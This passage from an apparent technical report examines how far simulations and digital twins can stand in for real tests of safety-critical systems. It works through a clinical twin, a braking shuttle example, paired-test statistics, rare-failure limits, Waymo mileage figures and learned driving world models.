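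Cornish and colleagues tested 1,442 hypotheses against 26,115 simulated patients, with a correction that kept the chance of any false rejection at 5% or less. Each hypothesis concerned the average of one quantity, such as blood chloride, after a particular series of treatments in a group of patients defined by sex, age and whether their values were above or below the median. It stated either that Pulse's average was no lower than the lower bound or that it was no higher than the upper bound.

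| Quantity | Rejected with the tightened bounds | Rejected with Manski's bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride | 24 of 94 | 1 of 46 |
| Sodium | 21 of 94 | 9 of 46 |
| Potassium | 13 of 94 | 0 of 46 |
| Skin temperature | 10 of 86 | 9 of 46 |
| Calcium | 5 of 88 | 0 of 46 |
| Glucose | 5 of 96 | 1 of 46 |
| Arterial carbon dioxide | 3 of 70 | 0 of 46 |
| Bicarbonate | 2 of 90 | 1 of 46 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 2 of 154 | 0 of 46 |
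| Six others together | 0 of 656 | 1 of 276 |

The researchers' main finding is that Pulse is not interventionally correct for these patients. It consistently put chloride and skin temperature too low, and sodium and glucose too high. Two counts in the text differ from those in the full table, but neither discrepancy affects this finding. The text reports rejections for ten quantities, while the table shows nine, with 85 rejections in all. The text also gives 1,442 hypotheses and the table 1,522, a difference equal to the 80 hypotheses for arterial pH, none of which the test rejected.

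A user can set Pulse's starting values for heart rate, breathing rate, and systolic and diastolic blood pressure, but the version tested starts the other quantities at default values. Of the 85 rejections, 83 concern quantities that start at a default. Pulse may therefore have been wrong partly because its simulated patients started in the wrong condition, and not only because it mispredicted their response to treatment. Either fault makes the twin incorrect, but the two need different fixes.

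Blood chloride has no natural limits like the 0 and 1 used for stopping in time, so the researchers kept the bounds finite by cutting off each quantity at roughly the 20th and 80th percentiles of the data they had set aside. A twin that is wrong only about extreme values, which are often the dangerous ones, could therefore pass.

None of the 162 hypotheses about heart rate failed, but this does not show that Pulse simulates heart rate correctly, because the bounds may have been too wide or the patients too few. In *Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins*, Farzi, Kipps and colleagues (2026) propose a rule that would prevent assessors from treating an absence of failures as confirmation. An assessor gives each claim about an untried treatment one of three results: Pass, Fail or Indeterminate. The result is Fail if any mandatory check fails, however well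 the twin does elsewhere, and Indeterminate if none fails but at least one is unresolved. Reproducing what happened to real patients is necessary for a Pass but not sufficient. Under this rule, the claim that Pulse is right about heart rate would be Indeterminate until somebody supplied evidence about the treatments that patients did not receive.

### Why comparing averages misled

Comparing a twin's average with the average in the records for the same treatments does not reliably show whether the twin is right. Cornish and colleagues show two such comparisons for bicarbonate. In one, the averages were close, but the test rejected the twin at the first hour. In the other, the averages were further apart, but the test did not reject the twin at any hour.

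In the braking table, a twin that predicts 97% for gentle braking is only 2 points from the recorded 95%, but it must be wrong because it is outside the bounds. A twin that predicts 60% for full braking is 35 points from the recorded figure, but it could still be right because drivers so rarely braked fully. The size of a mismatch means little until the assessor knows how often people took the action.

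### What would justify more confidence

A developer who wants to show that a twin is right about full braking needs new data, such as from a randomised trial, or an additional assumption. If a coin flip decides between full and gentle braking, the age of the pads cannot influence the choice, so the encounters with full braking are representative of all encounters in the trial, apart from chance. The result still applies only to encounters like those in the trial. Ruhrberg Estévez, Peck and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal inference and digital twins* that clinical trials typically exclude more than 75% of patients, and that up to 30% of those who enrol drop out.

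Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, explains that data are free of unmeasured confounding if each action depends only on recorded information and independent chance. A driverless shuttle's software meets this condition if its logs contain everything it used to choose each action, which gives it an advantage over human drivers. But if the software always does the same thing in the same situation, the logs contain no examples of the alternatives. The developer could let it choose at random between two braking profiles already known to be safe, though that would provide no evidence about a profile too dangerous to try.

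Cornish and colleagues prove that confounding is also absent if the recorded state and the action completely determine what happens next. That assumption may be reasonable for a motor on a test bench, but it fails for the shuttle's brakes if the logs omit pad wear, even though the brakes obey the laws of physics. If nobody has ever taken the action in comparable conditions, the twin's prediction depends on the physics and not on the records.

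Researchers who can't randomise often adjust for recorded differences and assume that nothing important is left over. This sometimes works. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues describe SyncTwin, a method that used British health records to estimate a treatment's effect on cholesterol and came close to the original randomised trial's result. The agreement supports the assumption for that treatment and outcome, but researchers could check it only because the trial existed. Sjoding and colleagues found that the severity score needed for a reliable answer varied with the patients, the size of the study and the strength of the confounding.

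Sensitivity analysis replaces the assumption of no confounding with an assumed limit on how strong the confounding can be. For example, the shuttle's engineers might argue that full braking would have worked in at least 75% of the encounters where drivers avoided it. This raises the lower bound on the overall rate from 0.095 to 0.095 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.77. In the invented fleet, the true figure for those encounters is about 73%, so the new interval excludes the true overall rate of 75%. An error of about two percentage points in the assumed limit has turned a correct but uninformative interval into a wrong one. An assessor should ask how far the limit could move before the claim fails, and what evidence supports the limit.

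*The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) states an assumption that developers often leave implicit. If a twin's error for the observed treatment is at most ε, its error for another treatment is at most ε + δ, where δ is a penalty for extrapolation. Laudy expects δ to be small between two doses of the same drug, but it may be large for a new treatment or one with a different mechanism. Similarly, a twin checked on gentle braking probably extends to slightly firmer braking, but not to braking that locks the wheels. Even ε is uncertain when it comes from confounded records, because the patients who received a treatment may differ from those who did not.

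A twin that matches average outcomes, even those measured in experiments, can still be wrong about some safety questions. Dadgostari and Nazemi compare a normal distribution with a shifted exponential one that has the same mean and variance. The probability of a value more than two standard deviations above the mean is 2.3% for the normal distribution and 5.0% for the exponential. If two twins used these distributions for errors in stopping distance, their averages and spreads would match, but one would predict more than twice as many dangerously long stops.

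Cornish and colleagues' method assumes that the process stays the same between testing and use. The bounds describe the campus, shuttles and pedestrians as they were in the year the drivers made the records. If the hospital then changes its tyre supplier or moves its main entrance, a twin may be right or wrong about the new conditions regardless of whether it survived every test.

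## How many real tests can a simulation replace?

Operating records don't show how full braking would have worked in encounters where drivers avoided it, so the shuttle's developer has to test it on the track. Each staged encounter needs a crew, a dummy and perhaps twenty minutes, while the twin can run thousands overnight. The developer would like to stage a few encounters, use them to correct the twin, and simulate the rest. This can work well for estimating averages, such as how far from pedestrians the shuttle usually stops, but much less well for the rare failures that the safety claim is about.

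### Correcting a twin with paired tests

A paired test is a real trial and a simulated trial of the same situation. For the moment, let Y(X) be the distance in metres between the pedestrian and the stopped shuttle, and f(g(X)) the same distance in the twin. Over 10,000 simulated encounters, the average distance is 2.4 metres. The crew also stages 100 encounters that the developer copies into the twin, and in these the real shuttle stops 0.3 metres closer to the pedestrian, on average, than the simulated one. The corrected estimate is 2.4 − 0.3 = 2.1 metres. In general:

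estimate = average of f(g(X)) over the simulations + average of Y(X) − f(g(X)) over the pairs

Statisticians call the second term the rectifier and the method prediction-powered inference. Astronomers, for example, can classify a few galaxy images by hand and use those labels to correct a program that classifies the rest.

The correction removes the twin's average error, however large it is, as long as the pairs and the simulations come from the same mix of encounters. If the crew stages every pair on dry asphalt but a quarter of the simulations have wet roads, the correction doesn't account for the twin's error on wet roads.

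The remaining uncertainty depends on how much the difference varies from one pair to the next. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, observe that the ideal simulator for this method differs from reality by a constant amount. A twin that always overstates the distance by exactly 0.3 metres is therefore as useful as a perfect one. A twin that overstates it by a metre half the time and understates it by a metre the other half is much less useful, even though its errors average to zero.

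### When more simulations stop helping

*Sim2Val* uses an older technique, control variates, which multiplies the simulated outcomes by a weight before correcting them. The weight is close to zero if the simulator predicts reality badly, so a poor simulator does little harm. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate, which is the square of its typical error, is:

variance = (Var(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ²k/(n + k))

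Here n is the number of pairs, k is the number of extra simulations, and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes across the pairs. A correlation of 1 means the simulated outcome follows the real one perfectly from trial to trial, and 0 means it doesn't follow the real one at all. The first factor is the variance that n real trials would give on their own. The second is the fraction of that variance that remains once the simulations are added.

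The table uses the formula to show how many real trials alone would be as precise as 100 pairs plus the extra simulations.

| Extra simulations | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 114 | 168 | 196 |
| 900 | 129 | 369 | 848 |
| 9,900 | 133 | 505 | 3,367 |
| Unlimited | 133 | 526 | 5,025 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the first 900 simulations are worth 29 real trials and the next 9,000 are worth 4. Extra simulations make the simulated average more precise, but only more pairs can improve the estimate of the difference between the twin and reality. Even with unlimited simulations, n pairs are worth at most n/(1 − ρ²) real trials.

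Without a weight, a weakly correlated simulator can make the estimate worse. The simple correction helps only if the differences Y(X) − f(g(X)) vary less than the real outcomes do. If real and simulated outcomes have the same variance, the variance of the differences is 2(1 − ρ) times that variance, so even unlimited simulations help only if the correlation ρ is above 0.5.

### What paired tests have saved

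*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, by Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, calls its version of the simple correction SureSim. The researchers tested a robot arm that picks up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and puts them on a plate or in a box. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1 by how far the arm got through the task. To make the simulated score less erratic, they averaged it over 20 slightly different starting positions for each real one.

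In the first experiment, the program controlling the arm had learned only to pick up a tomato, and the researchers tested it on other objects. The correlation was 0.72. The 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.187 wide with 60 real trials alone, and 0.16 wide with up to 700 extra simulations. Because an interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, reaching 0.16 with real trials alone would have taken about 82. This agrees with the researchers' report that simulation reduced the number of hardware trials needed by over 25%.

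They then tested π₀, a general-purpose robot program, with objects in four starting positions. The correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. The interval had stopped narrowing by about 500 extra simulations. When they left out the position where the arm did worst, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations saved nothing. The simulator reproduced the difference between the hard position and the easy ones, but not the smaller differences among the easy ones.

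Correlation therefore depends on the mix of tests as well as the simulator. This is awkward for a safety case, because a system that nearly always succeeds gives a simulator little variation to predict.

*Sim2Val* reports much larger savings in driving. Its researchers paired 138 real drives through intersections with simulated reconstructions of them, and added 781 simulations. For the distance to the nearest vehicle, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%. Matching that precision with real drives alone would have taken 807 drives. Because the correlation was so high, the main limit on precision was the number of simulations, and running more would have helped.

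| System and measurement | Pairs | Correlation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm trained on a tomato, score | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% of real trials saved |
| Arm with π₀, four positions, score | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% saved |
| Arm with π₀, three easier positions, score | 60 | −0.05 | Nothing saved |
| Car at intersections, nearest vehicle | 138 | 0.995 | Equal to 807 real drives |
| Four-legged robot, error in speed | 200 | 0.07 | Variance 0.3% lower |

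### Why the car gained more than the arm

The car's reconstructed scenes already contained the other vehicles, and the simulated car followed the real one's driving policy, so it passed them at nearly the same distance as the real car did. This is closer to replaying a result than to predicting one. The arm's simulator had to predict whether a gripper would hold an object, using a 3D model made from a single photograph, and a small error in shape or friction can change whether the object slips.

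The high correlation might not carry over to the extra simulations. *Sim2Val* is meant to use scenes from earlier tests and data-collection drives, which may have had a different driver. A car replaying its own drive stays near the recorded path, but in another driver's recording it may leave the path and see views that the simulator has to fill in. If the simulator is less accurate there, a correction learned from the pairs will be wrong for those scenes. SureSim has a similar weakness. Its extra simulations used objects from an online library instead of the real set, so its guarantee depends on the two collections being alike.

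The correlation also depends on what is measured. The distance to the nearest vehicle varies widely between intersections, and any faithful reconstruction will reproduce most of that variation. In another experiment, *Sim2Val* compared two kinds of driving simulation, one of them easier to run because the other road users don't react to the car. The correlation between the two was only about 0.43 for how often the car came within a second of a collision at intersections. At that level, even unlimited runs of the easier simulation would remove at most 18% of the variance unless the researchers also trained a model to improve the prediction.

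They did train such a model for the four-legged robot, which raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.62. By the paper's calculation, 145 pairs could then replace 200 real trials. However, training the model had already used 50 other pairs, so the net saving is about 5 trials in 200.

A simulator can rank systems correctly even if its results correlate weakly with real results on individual trials. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) found that simulated success rates became a reliable guide to real ones when averaged over 200 starting positions. Such averages are useful for choosing between robot programs, but the variance formula depends on the correlation between the simulated and real results of the same trial.

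Developers cannot know that correlation in advance, and a few dozen pairs give only a rough estimate of it. If 60 pairs give a correlation of 0.59, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.73. According to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), telling two correlations apart takes several hundred pairs.

A narrow interval is also of little use if it misses the true value too often. SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of pairs, as long as the trials are random draws from the conditions of use. *Sim2Val* estimates the variance from the pairs, and that estimate can be too low when there are few of them. When Badithela and colleagues tested the *Sim2Val* method on two simulators, with one standing in for reality, its intervals contained the true average less often as they added simulations.

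### Newer methods

*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for pairs. It trains a neural network to predict the real measurement from a description of the scene, using results from simulators, other countries or earlier versions of the driving policy. It then averages the network's predictions over scenes from the place of interest and corrects the average with real measurements that were not used to train the network. This correction removes any bias that the network introduces.

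The savings were moderate. For a driving policy trained in the United States and tested on German roads, using the American results cut the variance by 15% to 20%. The largest cut, 38.4%, came from using results of five earlier versions of a policy to evaluate a sixth, but that experiment used a more compute-intensive simulation in place of real tests. Luo and colleagues leave measures of rare, severe outcomes to future work, as *Sim2Val* does.

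Chen and Weng use simulators to choose bets in a test of each possible value of the true average. For each value, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against that value before each real trial. If the value is correct, the bets break even on average, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. They therefore reject every value against which the gambler reaches 20 units, and report the range that remains. Because the simulators affect only the bets, a bad simulator loses the gambler money and leaves the range wide, but the range still misses the true average at most 5% of the time.

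This method's range was on average about 52% narrower than those of nine other methods, and about 10% narrower with 10 or fewer real trials. Those averages exclude SureSim, which the researchers could apply to only one of their experiments because the others had no paired data.

Testers can also save real trials without a simulator by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. According to *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing a robot that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% takes about 356 independent trials of each. *Beyond Binary Success* (the paper on comparing robot programs, not the one on fine manipulation) reports that checking results as they arrived cut testing by up to 70%. That is more than SureSim saved, but it applies to choosing between two programs, not to measuring one.

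### Why rare failures still need real trials

If the shuttle fails to stop in a fraction p of encounters, the probability that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without a failure, an assessor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

The shuttle's claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 encounters therefore needs about 3,000 trials, or 1,000 hours at twenty minutes each. A single failure raises the number to about 4,700. The developer should plan for even more, because if the shuttle's true failure rate is 0.4 in 1,000 encounters, as the twin suggests, it has only a 30% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. To have an 80% chance of proving the claim, the developer would need about 12,000 trials.

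The trials also have to be independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials can be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a continuous run. Three thousand encounters with the same dummy in the same week's weather could all miss the same fault.

Pairs and simulations do not get round this limit. A real failure either also occurs in the twin or does not, so:

P(real failure) = P(both fail) + P(real shuttle fails, twin passes)
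≤ P(twin fails) + P(real shuttle fails, twin passes)

Simulations can measure the first term on the last line, 0.04%, as precisely as the developer likes, but only pairs can measure the second. If the crew runs 300 pairs and the two outcomes always agree, the second term could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%. The real failure rate could then be as high as 1.04%, about ten times the claimed limit. Another million simulations would not reduce the 1%, nor would they change the limit that a shared error sets on the likelihood ratio of a pass.

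The total falls to 0.1% only if the second term is at most 0.06%, and showing that takes about 5,000 pairs without a missed failure. Each pair includes a real trial, so this requires more real trials than the 3,000 needed to support the claim without a twin.

The variance formula doesn't help either. If no test in the pairs, real or simulated, shows a failure, the measured variance is zero, and a careless calculation would give a zero-width interval around a failure rate of zero.

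The betting method gives the same number. A gambler betting against a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 gains most from each failure-free trial by staking everything, which multiplies the money by 1/0.999. Turning 1 unit into 20 takes 2,995 failure-free trials, even if a perfect simulator chooses the bets. Any method that is valid for every simulator has this limit, because it must allow for a simulator whose results are unrelated to reality.

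### Assumptions that lower the limit

To use fewer real trials, the developer has to assume something about where the twin can be wrong, or by how much.

The developer could argue that the twin can miss a failure only in the dark or on wet ground, which together account for 5% of campus encounters. If the crew then runs all 300 pairs in those conditions and sees no disagreement, the chance of a missed failure is at most 5% of 1%, or 0.05%. Adding the twin's own 0.04% gives 0.09%, which is within the claim.

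But the claim now depends on the twin never missing a failure in the other 95% of encounters. If it misses failures at a rate of 0.2 per 1,000 dry daytime encounters, the total rises to 1.09 per 1,000 and the calculation no longer supports the claim. Testing would take 15,000 trials to show that the rate is below 0.2 per 1,000, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a long record of the same cameras and brakes working in daylight on other vehicles. The 5% is also an assumption until somebody counts encounters on the campus. As a future extension of SureSim, Badithela and colleagues suggest concentrating real trials where the simulator is least accurate.

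The developer could instead assume a limit on the size of the twin's errors. If the twin's predicted stopping distance is never wrong by more than half a metre, it can miss a failure only where the simulated shuttle stops with less than half a metre to spare. The developer can count those encounters in the twin. If 100,000 simulated encounters include 30 of them as well as the 40 failures, the real failure rate is at most 70 in 100,000, or 0.7 in 1,000.

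Three hundred pairs with errors under half a metre do not justify the word "never", since up to 1% of errors could still be larger. Fitting a curve to the observed errors doesn't solve this, because normal and shifted exponential curves differ even more for very large errors than for moderate ones. If the errors average zero with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the normal curve puts fewer than 1 in a million of them more than half a metre on the dangerous side, while the exponential curve puts about 2.5 in 1,000 there. If the exponential curve were correct, 300 pairs would contain no errors that large nearly half the time, so the crew might not notice that the normal curve was wrong.

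Physics supports a limit on braking errors better than a limit on camera errors. A survey can measure how much a road's grip varies, and stopping distance changes smoothly with speed and load. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) uses this kind of reasoning to bound a simulator's error over a system's whole state space, including untested states. The bound depends on parameters such as how sharply behaviour can change between neighbouring states. Assuming a limit on that change is reasonable for brakes but much harder to defend for a camera system, which might miss a pedestrian after a slight change in light. If the shuttle doesn't detect the person, the error in its stopping distance could exceed half a metre.

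Some guarantees assume that the simulator and reality differ only in certain ways. The guarantee in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) allows differences in how the situation begins and how it changes from one moment to the next. For the shuttle, this would cover weaker brakes or pedestrians who start closer to the road, but not real-world effects that the simulator leaves out, such as dirt on a lens.

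### Estimating crash rates from near misses

Dividing the number of near misses by a fixed figure, such as 200, ignores how near they were. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with unusually large or small values, uses that information to estimate a crash rate. For many kinds of data, the amounts by which observations pass a sufficiently high threshold approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution:

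P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ measures the typical size of the excesses, and the shape ξ measures how slowly larger ones become rarer. At ξ = 0, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−x/σ).

Suppose the shuttle has 2,000 encounters on the campus without hitting anyone, but stops less than 1 metre from the pedestrian in 100 of them. In those 100, the distance is on average 25 centimetres short of a metre. A collision is a shortfall of the full metre. The estimated failure rate depends on the shape:

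| Shape ξ | Share of these close encounters that would be collisions | Failures per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.4% | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 3.1% | 1.6 |

All three curves have the same average shortfall. With 100 near misses, the usual estimate of ξ is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction, so the data cannot show whether the shuttle meets its claim. Counting collisions alone would give an upper limit of 3/2,000, or 1.5 in 1,000, which is slightly lower than the 1.6 in the table. Unlike a count of zero collisions, the near misses also give a central estimate. They would be more valuable for a larger fleet, with enough near misses to determine the curve's shape.

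The curve also leaves out crashes that happen without earlier near misses, such as when a shuttle occasionally fails to detect a person. If that happens with 1 pedestrian in 2,000, the failure rate rises by 0.5 in 1,000, yet there is a 37% chance that 2,000 encounters include no such event.

In *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation*, Liu (2026) combines time to collision, minimum distance and other measures into one weighted risk score for driving scenarios, and recommends setting the weights partly from accident statistics. Engineers can use such a score to decide which scenarios to test first, but they would need crash data to convert it into a crash rate, and near misses were meant to replace that data.

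The best support for estimating crash rates from near misses would be a successful prediction. Researchers would record an estimate for a fleet and then count its crashes. Only a fleet with very high mileage would have enough crashes for that comparison.

### What 300 million miles can show

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The death rate for American drivers was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

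Ten years later, one company, Waymo, has reached the smaller of those distances. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. In late October, Alphabet's chief executive said that Waymo had passed 300 million autonomous miles, according to a Chinese news report, 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

Passing 275 million miles does not by itself show that Waymo's death rate is below the human one. That distance is enough only if nobody dies. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Waymo's main comparison combines fatal crashes with serious-injury crashes, regardless of fault. The human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is also an average for all American roads, while Waymo's published human benchmarks leave out freeways. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already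 mapped, according to Quartz (2026).

The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger because human drivers cause them more often. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. That implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. With 3 crashes in 271.3 million miles, the rate is below 0.029 per million miles with 95% confidence. That upper limit is about a seventh of the human benchmark of 0.21.

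Other fleets have driven far fewer miles. In December 2026, Tesla said its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles, though it was unclear whether this included supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). If all of those miles were driverless and nobody had died, the 95% upper limit on the death rate would be about 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

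Waymo uses its safety case to judge whether its cars are ready, and calls its road data retrospective validation. That data could not have supported the decision to start driving, because it was collected afterwards. It may not fully support the next software version either, since miles driven with earlier software are only a mapped proxy for the new version. *X4Val* treats results from earlier versions of a policy as auxiliary data and corrects them with tests of the current one. An assessor could ask for the same correction before counting a fleet's old miles as evidence for new software.

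## Does simulated evidence hold when the simulator or the tested system is a learned model?

The shuttle's digital twin calculates braking with an equation that an assessor can read and check. Some newer simulators, called world models, have no such equation. They learn from data how a scene changes in response to actions, and self-driving companies have begun to test their software in them.

### How a world model generates a drive

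*WorldLens* (2025), a benchmark for driving world models, describes the process as a loop:

1. The driving software receives generated camera video and outputs a control signal.
2. The simulator uses that signal to update the car's position and speed.
3. The world model generates the next frame from the new state.
4. The loop repeats until the car completes its route, hits something or leaves the road.

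In step 3, the model draws the next scene from a learned probability distribution p(o′ | o, a), where o is what the cameras show now, a is the action and o′ is what they show next. For the shuttle, o might be the last few images of a campus road, a might be full braking, and o′ would be the view a tenth of a second later, with the parked van slightly closer.

A physics simulator calculates the van's new position from speeds and forces, whereas a world model has only learned what usually comes next in recordings. Wang, Deng and colleagues list the resulting errors in *From Generation to Simulation* (2026): objects appear or vanish without cause, shapes drift, collisions defy physics, and the same action has different consequences at different times. They also examined 163 papers that present such systems and found only 6 that let a user query the state of objects or physical parameters during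 a run. An engineer can set the road's grip in a physics twin and watch the stopping distance change, but with most world models can at best request a rainy street, without learning how slippery it is.

Engineers can compare a 3D reconstruction of a recorded drive with the recording. However, the images break down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, as Waymo (2026) explains in announcing its own world model. A world model fills in the missing views, so Waymo can ask, for instance, whether its car could safely have gone ahead where it actually yielded. But the filled-in views are only plausible. If the cameras never saw behind a parked van, the model may put an empty pavement or a child there, and engineers cannot tell from the recording which is right.

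Errors can also build up, since each generated frame helps to produce the next. Including its reaction time, the shuttle needs 2.4 seconds to stop from 5 metres per second, or 24 frames at ten frames a second. If every frame adds 3 centimetres to the pedestrian's distance, the error is 72 centimetres by the end of the stop. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker's research team, measures this kind of decay by comparing the predicted outlines of objects with the true ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the score fell from 0.67 at the start to 0.17 after 30 steps.

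### A simulator that nobody has validated

Engineers normally use a simulator they trust to judge driving software they don't yet trust. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, argue that a world model doesn't fit this arrangement, because it is itself a trained and unverified system. A simulated crash may be the fault of the driving software or the simulator, and a pass may also result from a simulator error.

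Oefinger and colleagues trace much of the problem to the training data. Most driving world models learn from trips on which a human chose the actions, so their predictions are reliable only for combinations of scene and action that human drivers produced. The software under test chooses its own actions, and if it swerves where people nearly always brake, the world model has to extrapolate. They call this the action-coverage gap. It is likely to be widest in emergencies, which are important in safety tests but rare in recordings.

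They go too far in calling the gap between a world model and reality immeasurable. A single imagined drive has no real recording to compare it with, but a track crew can run paired tests, and the highest level of their own scheme requires a comparison with real outcomes. They also overrate older simulators. About two-thirds of the failures that Borg and colleagues found in PreScan did not recur in Pro-SiVIC. However, an engineer who finds such a disagreement can look up how each simulator moves its pedestrians, whereas in a world model that information is spread over billions of learned parameters.

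Good coverage would not be enough either, because unmeasured confounding would remain. A world model trained on the hospital's records would learn that full braking works 95% of the time, although the rate across the whole fleet is 75%.

### Five levels of evidence

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels, and a world model must satisfy each one before it can reach the next.

| Level | What an assessor may conclude | Evidence required |
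|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | Only that the video looks coherent | Scores for image quality and smoothness over time |
| L1: action-robust | Different actions produce different scenes | Generated drives that vary systematically with the commanded action |
| L2: envelope-declared | Results hold only under stated conditions and for a stated length of drive | A description of the training conditions, a limit on drift, and a detector that refuses unfamiliar inputs |
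| L3: failure-attributable | Engineers can tell a simulator failure from a driver failure | Known signs of simulator failure and a method for separating the two, calibrated on real failures |
| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Results within the stated conditions count as safety evidence | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes |

The envelope in L2 resembles a validation domain, except that the training data determine where it lies. Engineers have to find its edge statistically, and Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that general methods for doing so don't exist yet. Even a good detector can use only the information in its inputs. A shuttle's camera images are the same whether its brake pads are worn or new, so the detector would accept a hard stop on worn pads as familiar. Real trials at L4 would expose the error if some of them used worn pads.

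L4 is also a weaker requirement than its top rank suggests. If a world model showed half the real failure rate for every version of the shuttle's software, its rates would correlate perfectly with the real ones across versions. But that correlation would not limit how many failures the simulator misses, and the claim of 1 failure in 1,000 encounters needs such a limit.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends evaluating a specified claim instead of seeking one safety score for the whole model. Its example claim is that forecasts of pedestrian positions are calibrated over three seconds on city routes held out from training. For the shuttle, an assessor might check whether generated stopping distances on wet campus roads stay within 30 centimetres of measured ones. This claim is narrower than any of the five levels, and a track crew could test it in a week.

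### Vista and Epona

Oefinger and colleagues tried out the lower levels on two openly available driving models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. They had each generate 400 short drives, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres, such as a left curve or a stop, and compared the path in the generated video with the commanded path.

| Measurement | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Image and motion quality, standard score (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
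| The same, with more weight on motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Drives that followed the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Drives that ended within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Longest drive with an average error within 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Epona followed the driver's actions more accurately than Vista, but a developer who chose a simulator by its images would have picked Vista, which produced the better video. One pair of models can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a simulator's response to actions has to be tested separately from its image quality.

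Both models followed the right manoeuvre far more often than the 12.5% expected by chance, which is all that L1 requires. But neither would be much use for the shuttle. The limit of 1.8 metres is half the width of an American traffic lane, which is reasonable for staying in lane but too loose for stopping short of a person. Epona's error grew by about 0.53 metres per second, so it would reach about 1.3 metres over the 2.4 seconds of a stop. Both models also did badly when told to stop or to start from rest, and the shuttle's claim is about stopping.

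The measurements also have weaknesses. The researchers used another learned model to estimate the car's path in each generated video. Its estimates were off by an average of 0.77 metres on real video, and the error may be larger on generated video. The researchers generated Epona's drives themselves but took Vista's from an earlier benchmark. They compared each drive only with the command, not with a real vehicle's motion, so the test would not detect a world model that followed every command but showed a car stopping normally on ice.

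Newer models follow instructions better, at least for camera movement. On one set of scenes, Xiaomi's model scored 70.1 for following a prescribed camera path, compared with 44.3 for the best of the other models tested.

### When the driver and the simulator learn from the same recordings

Suppose the campus recordings contain hardly any patients pushing drip stands, so the driving software has not learned to recognise them and the world model has not learned to generate them. The simulated shuttle can then complete a million encounters without meeting the case it would fail. This shared error limits the likelihood ratio, however realistic the video looks.

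Xiaomi trains its world model partly on recordings from its own fleet, in which an automatic system labels objects, lane markings and traffic signals. If the driving software learned from the same labels, labelling errors would affect both the software and the world model. The two can also be linked more directly. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes a world model from the British company Wayve that can take the internal representations of a proprietary driving model as input. If a developer built test scenes from the representations of the driving model it was testing, anything missing from those representations might also be missing from the scenes.

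Broader training data can reduce the overlap. Waymo built its world model on Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model trained on a huge and varied collection of videos. The world model can therefore generate things the fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. The broader data helps more with what a scene contains than with how the car's sensors would register it. Waymo trained the model further to produce readings for its own lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If no Waymo car has ever encountered a tornado, Waymo has no real lidar recording of one to compare with the generated version.

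Xiaomi researchers took another approach and added simulated collisions. They used CARLA, a driving simulator built on a game engine, to disturb the car's own behaviour on otherwise unchanged routes. This gives the world model examples of actions that human drivers avoid, which narrows the action-coverage gap. But the consequences of those actions come from CARLA, so counting a pass in CARLA and a pass in the world model would partly count the same evidence twice.

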